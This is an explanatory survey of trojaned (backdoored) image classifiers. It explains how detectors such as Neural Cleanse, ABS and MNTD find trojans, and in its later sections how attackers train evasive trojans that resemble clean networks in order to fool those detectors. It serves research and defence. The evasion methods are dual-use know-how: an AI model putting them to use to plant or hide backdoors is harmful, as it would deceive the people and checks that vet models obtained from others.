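# Evasive trojans and whether they fool detectors they were not built against

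## What is a trojaned network, and when has it evaded an unseen detector?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters (weights), which a training procedure adjusts until the network answers correctly on a large set of examples. A trojaned network, called "backdoored" in many papers, has an extra behaviour that an attacker planted. It performs like a normally trained network on ordinary inputs, but gives an answer the attacker chose when the input contains a secret pattern. The planted behaviour can go unnoticed until the attacker uses it, because nobody can read millions of weights the way a programmer reads source code.

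Researchers have built detectors that try to tell trojaned networks from clean ones before anyone relies on the networks. Other researchers, acting as attackers, have responded by training evasive trojans, which make a trojaned network resemble a clean one. Anyone who has to trust a network made elsewhere needs to know whether evasive trojans fool only the detectors the attacker had in mind or also detectors the attacker never saw.

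### A digit classifier that outputs 8

An attacker can train a network that reads handwritten digits to output 8 whenever an image contains a small square of black and white pixels in a chosen position, such as the bottom right corner. The network still reads a 3 without the square as 3, but it reads a 3, a 5 or a 0 with the square as 8. The square is the trigger and 8 is the target label. The attack is called all-to-one because images of every class get the same label when they contain the trigger. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition in which every trojan was of this type.

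The example comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), who added a single bright pixel or a small pattern to the corner of digit images. Some of their trojans made the network read one chosen digit as another. Another, an all-to-all attack, raised every digit's label by one, so that a triggered 3 was read as a 4. The choice of attack affects detection because, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, some detectors assume that a trojan opens a shortcut from all other classes to a single one, and an all-to-all attack has no single target class.

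The corner square is a patch trigger: it overwrites the pixels in one region and leaves the rest of the image alone. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, introduced the other common kind, the blended trigger, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. For an image *x*, a pattern *k* and a mixing share *α* between 0 and 1, the triggered image is

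*αk* + (1 − *α*)*x*,

computed pixel by pixel. With *α* at 0.1, a pixel of brightness 200 under a pattern pixel of brightness 100 becomes 190, which few people would notice. Chen and colleagues blended in a Hello Kitty cartoon and, separately, random noise. The 2022 challenge used random patterns for both kinds of trigger and gave each patch its own size and position, so defenders had no single familiar square to look for.

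Two numbers describe how well a trojan works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network labels correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target label. An attacker wants both to be high, which is easy to achieve on digits. Gu and colleagues started from a clean network that was 99.5% accurate. When they used the single-pixel trigger to make one digit be labeled as another, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell, and at least 99.91% of triggered images received the false label.

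Even a clean network will have an ASR of about 10% if the triggered test set includes images that were already 8s, because it will assign those images to 8. The 2022 challenge required its evasive trojans to reach 97%, far above that baseline.

Trojans also differ in specificity, which is how far they respond to their own trigger and not to similar patterns. Chen and colleagues measured this as the success rate "with a wrong key", meaning how often a different pattern produced the target label on images of other classes. For a good attack, this rate should be 0%. In their example, one pair of reading glasses unlocks a face recognition system and another pair does not. Low specificity helps the defender because a search for triggers has more patterns it can find. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ*, a detector that checks for low specificity can catch such attacks very well.

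None of these measurements proves that somebody planted the behaviour. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on trojan detection, describes two other problems that can look like a trojan. A badly trained network may consistently misclassify some class, and a clean network usually has adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, carefully computed changes that cause errors nobody trained into it. Both produced false alarms throughout the programme. So when a detector finds a patch that turns digits into 8s, it still has to test whether the patch works better than would be expected on a clean network.

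### What the recipient can check

Gu and colleagues describe two ways a trojaned network can reach its victim. In one, a user sends an architecture and a training set to an outside company and gets weights back. In the other, the user downloads a trained network from a public repository and adapts it. In both cases, the obvious precaution is to test the network on images the supplier never had and accept it if its accuracy is high enough. The trojaned digit classifier passes this test because those images don't contain the trigger.

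Adapting the network to a new task doesn't reliably remove the trojan either. Gu and colleagues trained a trojan into a classifier of American traffic signs, then retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The Swedish classifier correctly classified 74.9% of clean images and 61.6% of images with the trigger.

The attacker in this setting can change the training data and the training procedure, or set weights by hand, as long as the network has the requested architecture and meets the accuracy requirement. Chen and colleagues studied a much weaker attacker, who can only slip a few images into someone else's training set. About 50 images in a set of some 600,000 were enough for an attack success rate above 90%. Evasive trojans mostly need the stronger attacker, because making a network resemble clean ones requires control over its training.

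Reese and colleagues considered an attacker who downloads a public model, plants a trojan and uploads the result under a similar name, and researchers have shown that tampered models can be distributed this way. But Reese and colleagues also write that "hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild", and scans of public repositories with the programme's detectors found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. The evidence on evasion therefore comes almost entirely from trojans that researchers made themselves.

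Defences can enter at three points, which Xu and colleagues separate as follows:

- A dataset-level detector examines training data for planted examples. The recipient of a finished network usually has no training data to examine, and some attacks never touch it.
- An input-level detector examines each input as it arrives and tries to recognise one that will set off a trojan. It can work only once the network is in use, and its chance to catch the trigger comes when the attacker presents it.
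- A model-level detector examines the network itself and decides whether it contains a trojan, without any triggered input to go on.

The evasive trojans discussed here target model-level detectors. Studies give these detectors different amounts of access, and a trojan that evades a detector with more access has passed a harder test. Xu and colleagues let their detector only query the network, read its output probabilities, and use a small set of clean data. The organisers of the 2022 challenge gave detectors the network's weights, set no limit on clean images, and supplied a labelled set of trojaned and clean networks to learn from.

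### AUROC, and why 0% is a perfect score in reverse

Most detectors give each network a suspicion score rather than a verdict. The standard measure of the scores' quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Here are the scores that three invented detectors, P, Q and R, give to eight networks.

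| Network | Truth | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | trojaned | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| 2 | trojaned | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| 3 | trojaned | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 4 | trojaned | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | clean | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| 6 | clean | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| 7 | clean | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| 8 | clean | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.40 |

Four trojaned and four clean networks make sixteen pairs of one trojaned and one clean network. Under P, trojaned networks 1 and 2 each outscore all four clean networks, and 3 and 4 each outscore three. The trojaned network therefore scores higher in fourteen of the sixteen pairs, which gives an AUROC of 87.5%.

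Q scores every trojaned network below every clean one, so its AUROC is 0%. Flagging the *low* scores therefore finds all four trojans with no false alarms. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) explain in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* that an AUROC under 50% means the order of the two groups is inverted, but the scores still separate them. Negating every score reverses the order of each pair, so an AUROC of *a* becomes 1 − *a*, and a detector at 20% becomes one at 80%.

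A defender who runs Q exactly as published will accept every trojaned network, so the detector has failed. But the attacker's success is fragile. Q still separates trojaned networks from clean ones, and a few labelled examples would reveal that its scores are reversed. An attacker who wants to hide should therefore aim for 50%. The scoring rule of the 2022 challenge instead rewarded teams for pushing two detectors below 50%, and Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that negating those detectors' scores would have exposed the trojans at better than chance.

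The number of networks determines how close to 50% a detector's score must be to be consistent with guessing. With 200 trojaned and 200 clean networks, as in the challenge's evasion track, a detector that assigns scores at random will land between roughly 44% and 56% in 95% of trials, so differences of a point or two near 50% can easily arise by chance.

A detector's scores can still distinguish trojaned networks from clean ones when its AUROC is exactly 50%. R has an AUROC of 50% because trojaned networks 1 and 2 score higher than every clean network, while 3 and 4 score lower. But every trojaned network scores far from 0.5 and every clean one scores near it, so a detector that measured distance from 0.5 would separate them perfectly. An AUROC of 50% shows only that ranking the networks from low to high score does no better than chance. The scores contain no information about which networks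 are trojaned only if trojaned and clean networks have the same distribution of scores.

AUROC also does not supply a threshold, which matters more to a buyer than to a researcher. Two detectors with equal AUROCs can differ widely in how many trojans they catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms. Researchers use AUROC anyway because the alternatives distort the comparison more. The US programme first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. According to Reese and colleagues, teams whose detectors already separated the networks reasonably well spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities, and the programme switched to AUROC.

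### Which detector has the trojan evaded?

Evasion matters only if the trojan still works. Networks with no trojan would also give a detector an AUROC near 50%, so a claim of evasion needs a high ASR and normal clean accuracy as well. Even then, "it evades the detector" can mean four different things.

The weakest form of evasion is against a fixed detector that the attacker used in training. The attacker sees how the detector scores the digit classifier and adjusts the classifier's weights until the score looks clean, while the defender changes nothing. This shows that the detector has a blind spot that training can find. The two detectors that teams in the 2022 challenge pushed below 50% were fixed in this sense.

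A defender can also keep the detector's design and retrain its parameters on labelled examples of the new evasive networks and of clean ones. The challenge did this for its third detector, a meta-classifier (a classifier whose inputs are whole networks), training it on part of each team's submitted networks and testing it on the rest. Hiding from a retrained detector is much harder than hiding from a frozen one, because retraining can shift the detector's blind spots. *Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, 2024) models this as a co-evolution in which an attacker who knows the detector retrains the trojaned network, and the detector then recalibrates. Results from such a contest are hard to interpret without knowing which side adapted last.

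The robust detector of Xu and colleagues falls between these two cases. When it runs, it redraws part of itself at random and tunes the rest to match, so that even an attacker who knows the whole design can't know which version will be used. The random redraw kept its AUROC at about 90% against such attackers, without any examples of the new trojans.

Other detectors had already been published but played no part in training or selecting the trojans. These are held-out detectors, and an AUROC near 50% on one of them is the first result that counts as evading an unseen detector. The result means more if the detector is very different from those used to make the trojans. Two methods that both search for a trigger by optimisation may share a weakness, in which case fooling the second after the first is not surprising. The challenge's organisers picked their three main published baselines because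 each takes a distinct approach, so evading all three is more informative than evading three variants of one idea.

The hardest detector to evade is one designed after the evasive trojans, by someone who knows they exist and may have examples to study. This detector is also held out, and the attacker can prepare for it only by leaving very little to find. The final round of the 2022 challenge tested this case, and the competing teams' detectors succeeded on trojans that had evaded the older ones.

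The attacker can't change the digit classifier's weights after handing it over, but its new owner can keep testing it with each new detector that appears. This helps the defender only if one that catches the trojan appears before the attacker shows the network the square.

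## What do model-level detectors look for?

A model-level detector isn't given the attacker's trigger, so it has to rely on other traces of the trojan. In the digit classifier that outputs 8, changing a few pixels might make it classify any image as an 8, a single neuron might be able to force an 8, or the weights might have slightly unusual statistics. Experiments on evasive trojans repeatedly use six detectors. Three are published methods (Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD), and three are simple checks of clean accuracy, responses to random triggers and parameter statistics.

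### Neural Cleanse: a label that is too easy to reach

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) starts from the idea that a trojan creates a shortcut. To make a clean network read a 3 as an 8, you have to change a fair number of pixels, and a 1 needs different changes from a 3. In the trojaned network, the same small square works on every digit, so the smallest change that turns all images into 8s should be unusually small. The defender doesn't know that the target label is 8, so they search for the smallest such change for every label. This search is called trigger inversion.

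The search describes a candidate trigger by a pattern *Δ*, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask *m*, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The mask sets how far the pattern replaces the image *x*:

*x′* = (1 − *m*)*x* + *mΔ*,

computed pixel by pixel. For each label *y*, Neural Cleanse looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

*ℓ*(*y*, *f*(*x′*)) + *λ*|*m*|

over a set of clean images. Here *f*(*x′*) is the network's output, and the loss *ℓ* is large when the network gives *y* a low probability. The size of the mask, |*m*|, is the sum of its values. Without this penalty, the search could paint an 8 over the whole image, which would work on any network. The weight *λ* sets how much a large mask costs, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that more than 99% of the images still received label *y*.

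Suppose the search gives mask sizes of 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 100, 102, 105 and 110 for the other nine digits, and 20 for the digit 8. (These numbers are invented.) An outlier test based on the median absolute deviation (MAD) decides whether 20 is abnormally small:

1. The median of the ten sizes is 99.
2. The distances from 99 are 9, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 3, 6 and 11 for the other digits, and 79 for the 8.
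3. The median of those distances, the MAD, is 3.5.
4. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 5.19. This constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution.
5. The anomaly index of a label is its distance divided by 5.19. For the 8 it is 79 / 5.19, or about 15.

The threshold is 2, so the test flags label 8 as a target. The mask of size 110 also has an index above 2, but the test ignores it because a label that is unusually *hard* to reach is not a sign of a trojan. The test uses medians because the outlier barely affects them. With a mean and standard deviation, the mask of size 20 would inflate the standard deviation so much that the mask would lie less than three standard deviations from the mean.

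Suppose the search for label 8 had returned 92. The median and the MAD stay the same, the index for label 8 drops to 7 / 5.19, or about 1.3, and the test flags nothing. The network could still contain a trojan with an attack success rate of 100%, because Neural Cleanse measures only whether one label is much easier to reach than the rest.

A threshold of 2 is also fairly loose. If the mask sizes of clean labels were normally distributed, about 2.3% would be small enough to cross it by chance, which would flag roughly one in five clean ten-label networks. Wang and colleagues tested a face recognition network with 1,283 labels, where the same rate would produce about 29 false flags. They got 23, plus the true target. Ranking networks by their anomaly index is a better way to compare them than relying on the cutoff.

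In the original tests, all six trojaned networks had an index above 3, and all six clean counterparts stayed below 2. The recovered triggers were close to the real ones but not identical. One real trigger was a 4×4 white square on digit images, with a mask size of 16. The search found a pattern of size 12 in the same place, because part of the square was enough to activate the trojan.

Wang and colleagues also found cases where the method fails. On 32×32-pixel traffic signs, it could no longer distinguish the trojaned label from the others once the trigger square was larger than 14×14. On digits, the largest trigger they could detect covered 18% of the image. The outlier test also failed when more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels had their own trojans, because small masks were no longer rare enough to stand out, although the search still recovered the triggers. A trojan that works only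 on some classes escapes a search for a pattern that works on all of them. Searching each pair of source and target labels addresses this, but requires 90 searches instead of 10 for a digit classifier.

Neural Cleanse can find a blended trigger even though it covers the whole image, because mask values can be fractions. A pattern with a mixing share of 0.1 over the 784 pixels of a digit image corresponds to a mask of size 78.4. When Xu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on digit trojans, its AUROC was 89.9% for blended triggers and 92.4% for patches. On small colour photographs, it was only 57.2% for blended triggers and 53.7% for patches. On all-to-all digit trojans, which have no single target label, it was 51.5%.

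### ABS: one neuron that forces one label

A search over pixels can also find the wrong pattern. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a trojan into a photograph classifier so that a yellow rectangle produced the label "airplane". Neural Cleanse recovered something like the rectangle in 60% of runs and something like a wing in the other 40%, depending on its random starting point. A wing is a real feature of airplanes, and a mask that draws one is not unusually small.

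ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) narrows the search by first examining the network's neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, and passes it to the next layer. Liu and colleagues reasoned that training on a trigger would leave at least one neuron that pushes the output toward the target label whenever its activation is in a certain range, whatever the image shows.

The method runs the network on one clean image per label. It then varies a single neuron's activation while holding the rest of the layer at the recorded values, and records the output for every label. In Liu and colleagues' example, a neuron has an activation of 20 on an ordinary image. When they raise it to about 70, the output for the target label rises from 0.1 to 1.2.

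Many healthy neurons strongly affect some label, so ABS uses two filters. For each label, it counts only the *smallest* rise across the images of other classes. It then scores the neuron by the gap between the label with the largest rise and the runner-up. Take three invented neurons in the digit classifier:

- Neuron A raises the output for 8 by at least 6 on every image and raises no other label by more than 1. Its score is at least 5.
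- Neuron B raises 8 by 9 on images of 3s, but by only 0.5 on images of 1s. Its rise for 8 counts as 0.5.
- Neuron C raises 8 by 7 and 0 by 6.5 on every image, perhaps because it responds to closed loops. Its score is 0.5.

ABS keeps the ten highest-scoring neurons and tries to build a trigger for each. It searches for a small pattern that drives the chosen neuron to the suspicious range while leaving its neighbours in the layer nearly unchanged. For a healthy neuron this is often impossible, because the same part of the image also drives other neurons. ABS then adds each pattern to clean images and measures how many of them receive the target label. A network is suspect if the pattern for one of its candidate neurons produces the target label far more often than patterns built for randomly chosen neurons.

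Liu and colleagues tested 177 trojaned and 144 clean networks. Most of the triggers recovered from trojaned networks worked on every image, and the least successful worked on 77%. But in two groups of clean networks, the best pattern worked on 80%. It looked like a pair of antlers and made the network label most photographs "deer". The test used about one image per label, so a single changed answer moves the score by ten points or more and could account for the gap between this 80% and the 90% found in some trojaned networks.

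Tao (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, uses the term natural backdoors for patterns that nobody planted, such as the antlers. Tao attributes them to biases in low-level image features and points out that an attacker can exploit them like planted ones. A search of a clean network doesn't always find one. Mirzaei (2025), in *DISTIL*, recovered only noisy patterns from clean networks, and these had little structure and transferred poorly.

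Liu and colleagues state that ABS assumes the trigger works on inputs of almost any class and that stimulating one neuron is enough to raise the target label's score. ABS can miss a trojan that needs several neurons to act together. Testing groups of neurons takes much more computation, since a layer of 1,000 neurons contains 499,500 pairs.

Liu and colleagues found that ABS detected trojans far better than Neural Cleanse, especially for large triggers and when few clean images were available. But Neural Cleanse outscored ABS on the harder trojans in the 2022 challenge.

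### MNTD: learning the difference from examples

Neural Cleanse and ABS are each built on an assumption about what a trojan looks like. MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), by Xu and colleagues, is a meta-classifier that instead learns this from shadow networks, which the defender trains for the purpose.

For each task, Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned shadow networks. Each trojaned network had a random target label and a trigger of random size, position, pattern and transparency. They call this jumbo learning. The defender needs little data because the shadow networks don't have to classify well. On photographs, the detector worked even though the shadow networks were only 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the networks under test.

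MNTD feeds the network ten query images and collects the outputs. A digit classifier returns ten class scores per query, which makes 100 numbers, and the meta-classifier, a small two-layer network, turns those into a suspicion score. The choice of queries matters, since clean and trojaned networks give much the same answers on most inputs. MNTD therefore trains the queries as well. They start as random noise, and training adjusts their pixels together with the parameters *θ* of the meta-classifier to minimise

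Σᵢ *L*(META(*fᵢ*(*x*₁), …, *fᵢ*(*x*₁₀); *θ*), *bᵢ*),

where *fᵢ* is a shadow network, *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ are the queries, and *bᵢ* is 1 if the network contains a trojan and 0 if not. The loss *L* is large when the meta-classifier gets the answer wrong. Training can work backwards from this error through the shadow network to each query pixel. The finished queries don't have to resemble digits or any real trigger. They only have to draw different outputs from clean and trojaned networks.

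Preparation took about 14 hours for the digit task. After that, checking a network took 2.6 milliseconds, against 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse.

In 2019 experiments, MNTD averaged an AUROC of 97% across images, speech, electricity records and film reviews. It also scored 99.95% on all-to-all digit trojans, although the trojaned shadow networks it was trained on all had a single target label. It scored between 81% and 90% on a cat-versus-dog task with architectures that were not in its training set. Training on trojaned networks was essential, since a version trained only on clean ones scored 61.6% on digit trojans with patch triggers and no better than chance on those with blended triggers.

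What MNTD learns depends entirely on its examples. It is the meta-classifier that the organisers of the 2022 challenge retrained on each team's submissions.

### Keeping part of the detector random

When Xu and colleagues gave an attacker the finished queries and meta-classifier, the attacker's trojans always evaded MNTD, with negligible loss of accuracy and attack success.

In MNTD-robust, the defender sets the meta-classifier's parameters to random numbers, keeps them fixed, and trains only the queries. This can work because training finds queries whose outputs the random classifier scores higher for trojaned networks than for clean ones. The defender can draw new random numbers for each batch of networks without retraining the shadow networks, which is the step that takes the most computation.

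To test it, Xu and colleagues had the attacker draw a random classifier too, tune queries for it, and train trojans that evaded this private copy. The defender then examined the trojans with a different draw. Here are the AUROCs for the image tasks:

| Trojans | MNTD | MNTD-robust | MNTD-robust, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch | 99.77% | 99.37% | 88.54% |
| Digits, blended | 99.99% | 99.54% | 81.86% |
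| Photographs, patch | 91.95% | 96.97% | 94.83% |
| Photographs, blended | 95.45% | 84.39% | 75.60% |

MNTD-robust's average over all nine tasks fell from 96% to 89% under attack, and it did worse on every task. Xu and colleagues write that detection improved in some cases, but their figures show an improvement only when MNTD-robust under attack is compared with ordinary MNTD facing ordinary trojans.

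The drop of nearly 18 points on blended digits means that some of the evasion carried over from the attacker's copy to a version the attacker had never seen, though most of it did not. The attacker prepared against only one random draw, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who trains against many.

### Three simpler checks

Mazeika and colleagues used simpler detectors alongside the published ones in *How Hard Is Trojan Detection in DNNs?* (2023), the companion paper to the challenge. The Chinese-language reading notes *论文阅读笔记* describe how they work.

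The **clean accuracy** detector measures accuracy on ordinary test images and treats a lower value as more suspicious, on the idea that learning a trojan makes a network slightly worse at its main task. The drop can be tiny. In the networks of Xu and colleagues, average accuracy on digits was 98.47% without a trojan and 98.35% with a patch trojan, a difference of 12 images in a test set of 10,000. If the accuracies of clean networks vary by half a point from one training run to the next, a difference of 12 images will be indistinguishable from that variation. The defender also needs to know what accuracy to expect from a clean network of the same design.

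**Response to random triggers.** The specificity detector stamps random patterns on clean images and averages the network's class probabilities over all of them. It then computes the entropy of that average,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* runs over the average probabilities of the classes. Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread out and low when they pile up on one class. Suppose the test set contains equal numbers of all ten digits. If the random patterns don't disturb the network, each class gets about 10% and the entropy is 3.32 bits. If half of the random patterns set off a trojan with target label 8, the 8 gets 55%, every other digit gets 5%, and the entropy drops to 2.42 bits.

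The detector has to average the network's predictions across images before computing entropy. A network is usually confident about each image whether or not it has a trojan, so the entropy of a single prediction is low either way. The entropy of the average is low only when those confident predictions favor the same class.

The defender can use this detector without knowing the real trigger or searching for it, but must make a fair guess at the kind of trigger, because random black-and-white patches may never set off a trojan that responds to a faint pattern over the whole image. Clean networks can also misbehave on images with random patches, so the defender has to compare the entropy with that of clean networks under the same patterns. This detector cannot find a trojan with high specificity.

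**Parameter statistics.** The parameter-statistics detector (Param) examines a network's weights without running it. It computes summary statistics of the weights and feeds them to a logistic regression, which multiplies each statistic by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the network contains a trojan. Suppose the weights in the last layer have a standard deviation of about 0.050 in clean networks and 0.053 in trojaned ones. The regression would learn a positive coefficient for that statistic, and several such small differences can together produce a clear prediction.

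The summary is necessary because networks have so many weights. One of the medium-sized image classifiers that Liu and colleagues tested has 966,986 weights. A classifier given all of them, but only a few hundred example networks, could easily separate the examples by accidental differences that don't help it classify new networks. Statistics such as a layer's mean also stay the same when the layer's neurons are reordered, which moves many weights but doesn't change what the network computes.

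A detector that learns from example networks, whether it reads weights or outputs, can pick up any difference between the trojaned and clean ones. If someone trained the trojaned networks for longer, the detector could learn to recognise long training. Xu and colleagues guarded against this in their tests by training both groups with the same settings, apart from the random starting weights and the planted examples.

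### Behaviour, recovered triggers and weights

The six detectors fall into three groups according to what they finally judge.

| Detector | What it judges | Trace it depends on | Needs labelled example networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Behaviour on ordinary images | Slightly more errors | No |
| Specificity | Behaviour on randomly stamped images | Outputs pile up on one label | No |
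| MNTD | Behaviour on tuned queries | A learned difference in outputs | Yes |
| Neural Cleanse | A recovered trigger | One label with an unusually small mask | No |
| ABS | A recovered trigger | One neuron that forces one label | No |
| Parameter statistics | Weights | Shifted summary statistics | Yes |

ABS fits this grouping least well because it starts with internal activations, but its result still depends on whether the recovered pattern works as a trigger. It is therefore more similar to Neural Cleanse than their different starting points suggest.

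A trojan that evades a detector based on a network's behaviour may still be detectable in the weights. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones on unchanged. If you double all the weights and the bias feeding such a neuron and halve the weights leading out of it, the network produces the same output for every input. MNTD could not detect this change with any set of queries, but a detector that reads the weights could.

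Mazeika and colleagues scored the evasion track of the 2022 challenge with MNTD, the accuracy detector and the specificity detector, which all test a model's behaviour. So a team could win the track without hiding its trojans from a trigger search or from anyone who examined the weights.

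## How are trojans trained to resemble clean networks?

Most early work on hiding trojans made the trigger faint or natural-looking so that nobody would notice it in an image. This does not make the trojaned network harder to tell from a clean one. In *How Hard Is Trojan Detection in DNNs?*, submitted to the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Mazeika, Zou and colleagues tried to disguise the network itself. The organisers of the 2022 challenge used versions of this method to make most of their trojans.

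A standard trojaned network usually starts from random weights and learns its main task and the trigger together, while an evasive one starts from a clean network that is already trained. The attacker trains a clean digit classifier *g*, copies it, and keeps training the copy *f* until it classifies images with the corner square as 8s. During this second stage, the attacker also penalizes differences between *f* and *g*.

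The training procedure minimises a sum of three losses:

*L*(task) + *L*(trojan) + *L*(evasion).

Training a standard trojan requires only two losses: the task loss, which is high when *f* misclassifies ordinary images, and the trojan loss, which is high when *f* fails to output 8 on images with the square. Each is a cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that *f* gives to the desired label. If *f* gives the 8 a probability of 5% on a triggered image, the trojan loss is about 3.0. If the probability is 99%, the loss is 0.01.

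The evasion loss conflicts with the trojan loss. An exact copy of the clean network *g* would have no trojan, because it would still read a 3 with the square as a 3. Training therefore has to change the network enough to install the trojan while keeping the change otherwise as inconspicuous as possible. The three terms of the evasion loss are distribution matching, specificity and randomization.

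### Distribution matching

The distribution matching term penalises two distances between the trojaned network and its clean starting point: the distance between their parameters, *θ*(*f*) and *θ*(*g*), and the distance between their outputs on the same image, *f′*(*x*) and *g′*(*x*).

These outputs are logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before converting them into probabilities. Two networks can have nearly the same probabilities but very different logits. If one network gives the correct digit a logit of 10 and the other nine digits 0, its probability for the correct digit is 99.96%. If a second network gives the correct digit a logit of 20 instead, its probability is also close to 100%, but a detector with access to the logits can tell the two networks apart.

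The term takes its inspiration from the 1-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It is also called the earth mover's distance, because it gives the least average distance that one would have to move a pile of earth to turn it into another pile. For a distribution *P* of clean networks and a distribution *Q* of trojaned ones, it is

*W*(*P*, *Q*) = inf E‖*a* − *b*‖,

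where *a* is a clean network, *b* is a trojaned one, and the infimum (the greatest lower bound) runs over all ways of pairing the two distributions.

In an example with one number per network, two clean networks have the values 10 and 20. The attacker turns the first into a trojaned network with the value 19 and the second into one with the value 11. Each trojaned network is 9 away from the clean network it came from. But the Wasserstein distance between the clean and trojaned sets is only 1, which is the average distance when 10 is paired with 11 and 20 with 19.

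Mazeika, Zou and colleagues pair each trojaned network with the clean network it started from, rather than searching for the best pairing. The Wasserstein distance is the infimum of the average distance over all possible pairings, so the average under this pairing is an upper bound, and making it small makes the Wasserstein distance small too. This may keep a trojaned network closer to its starting point than necessary, because it only has to resemble *some* clean network.

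The Wasserstein distance is useful here because it shrinks gradually as the two sets of networks approach each other, which gives training a gradient to follow. Some other measures depend only on how much two distributions overlap. Two finite collections of networks with real-valued weights almost never share a member, so those measures would show them as completely different whether the weights differed by a millionth or by a million. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), which introduced the distance into the training of image generators, stresses that a training loss should change continuously with the parameters.

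In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the system that *Wasserstein GAN* modifies, a generator learns to fool a second network that is learning to tell generated examples from real ones. An attacker could similarly train trojaned networks to fool a second network that is learning to tell them from clean ones. According to the reading notes *论文阅读笔记*, Mazeika, Zou and colleagues thought a GAN-based loss would take too much computation. If each trojaned network is instead paired with a fixed clean network, the attacker can train each one separately and doesn't need the second network.

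Zheng et al. (2023) prove in *On the Existence of a Trojaned Twin Model* that, under mild assumptions, there is a trojaned network whose outputs are very close to the clean network's. The theorem covers only outputs, and two networks with nearly the same outputs can still have recognisably different weights.

### Specificity

If a trojan responds to many patterns besides its own trigger, a defender can detect it by stamping random patterns on images. To prevent this, an attacker can train the network to give the correct labels for images with wrong triggers. Nguyen and Tran used this approach in 2021.

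Training a trojaned network to ignore wrong triggers can make it suspiciously robust, because clean networks make mistakes on images with random patches. A patch can cover the stroke that distinguishes a 3 from an 8, for example. Suppose a clean digit classifier misreads 15% of images with random patches, while the trojaned one misreads only 2%. If the clean network's wrong answers are mostly one or two digits, the specificity detector will rank the trojaned network as cleaner than the clean one, and a defender who reverses the scores will catch it.

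The specificity term compares the trojaned network *f* with the clean network *g* instead of with the correct label. For an image *h*(*x*) with a wrong trigger inserted, it trains *f*(*h*(*x*)) to match *g*(*h*(*x*)). If the clean network mistakes a 3 stamped with a wrong trigger for a 5, the trojaned network should make the same mistake.

Which wrong triggers the network learns to ignore depends on which ones the attacker uses in training. If the real trigger is a 5×5 square of black and white pixels, a random patch of the same size in the same place will match it on about half of the 25 pixels, and only about one patch in 500 will match on 20 or more. Training on random wrong triggers therefore does little to teach the network to ignore near misses, such as the real square with two pixels changed. The specificity detector will rarely test a near miss either, but a trigger search can find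 one because it moves towards patterns that activate the trojan.

### Why closeness was not enough

With distribution matching, the trojaned networks stayed close to their clean starting points but, as a side effect, moved away from them in similar directions. Mazeika, Zou and colleagues called this "emergent coordination". It let the parameter-statistics detector, a logistic regression on summaries of the weights, pick out the trojans easily.

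Trojaned networks can become easier to detect by staying close to clean ones, as an idealised example shows. Each network is described by 400 statistics, which vary independently among clean networks, each with a standard deviation of 1. Installing a trojan raises every statistic by 0.1.

- For any single statistic, a shift of 0.1 disappears in the ordinary variation. A detector that uses one statistic gets an AUROC of about 53%.
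- Adding up all 400 statistics gives a total that is 40 higher for trojaned networks. The total's standard deviation among clean networks is only 20, because independent variations partly cancel. A detector that uses the total gets an AUROC of about 92%.

Each trojaned network lies a distance of 2 from its own clean starting point, while two unrelated clean networks typically lie about 28 apart. The attack therefore succeeds very well by the measure that distribution matching uses. The linear detector still catches it because that detector relies on a direction in which many networks have moved together, regardless of how far each one has moved.

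Training didn't prevent this shared direction partly because it used fixed pairs. The loss for each trojaned network depends only on that network and its clean partner, so it can't penalise a direction for being shared with other trojaned networks. A discriminator that compared many trojaned networks with many clean ones, as in a GAN, could have done so.

It is less clear why the runs arrive at similar solutions. One plausible reason is that they all face nearly the same problem, which is to make a small pattern override the evidence for every other digit while changing the weights as little as possible. The smallest changes that work may affect the same layers in similar ways. Another possibility is that the extra stage of training that every evasive trojan went through shifts the statistics of the weights by itself, regardless of the trigger. Testing clean networks that had gone through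 the same extra stage without a trigger would distinguish the two explanations.

The challenge provides further evidence of a shared pattern. Mazeika and colleagues report that the Exness team computed simple summary statistics for each layer's parameters and trained simple regressors on them. This worked well on the networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs). The organisers had trained the trojans among those networks with similarity and specificity losses, and they don't mention randomization when describing these networks. The parameter-statistics detector works in almost exactly the same way as the Exness team's method.

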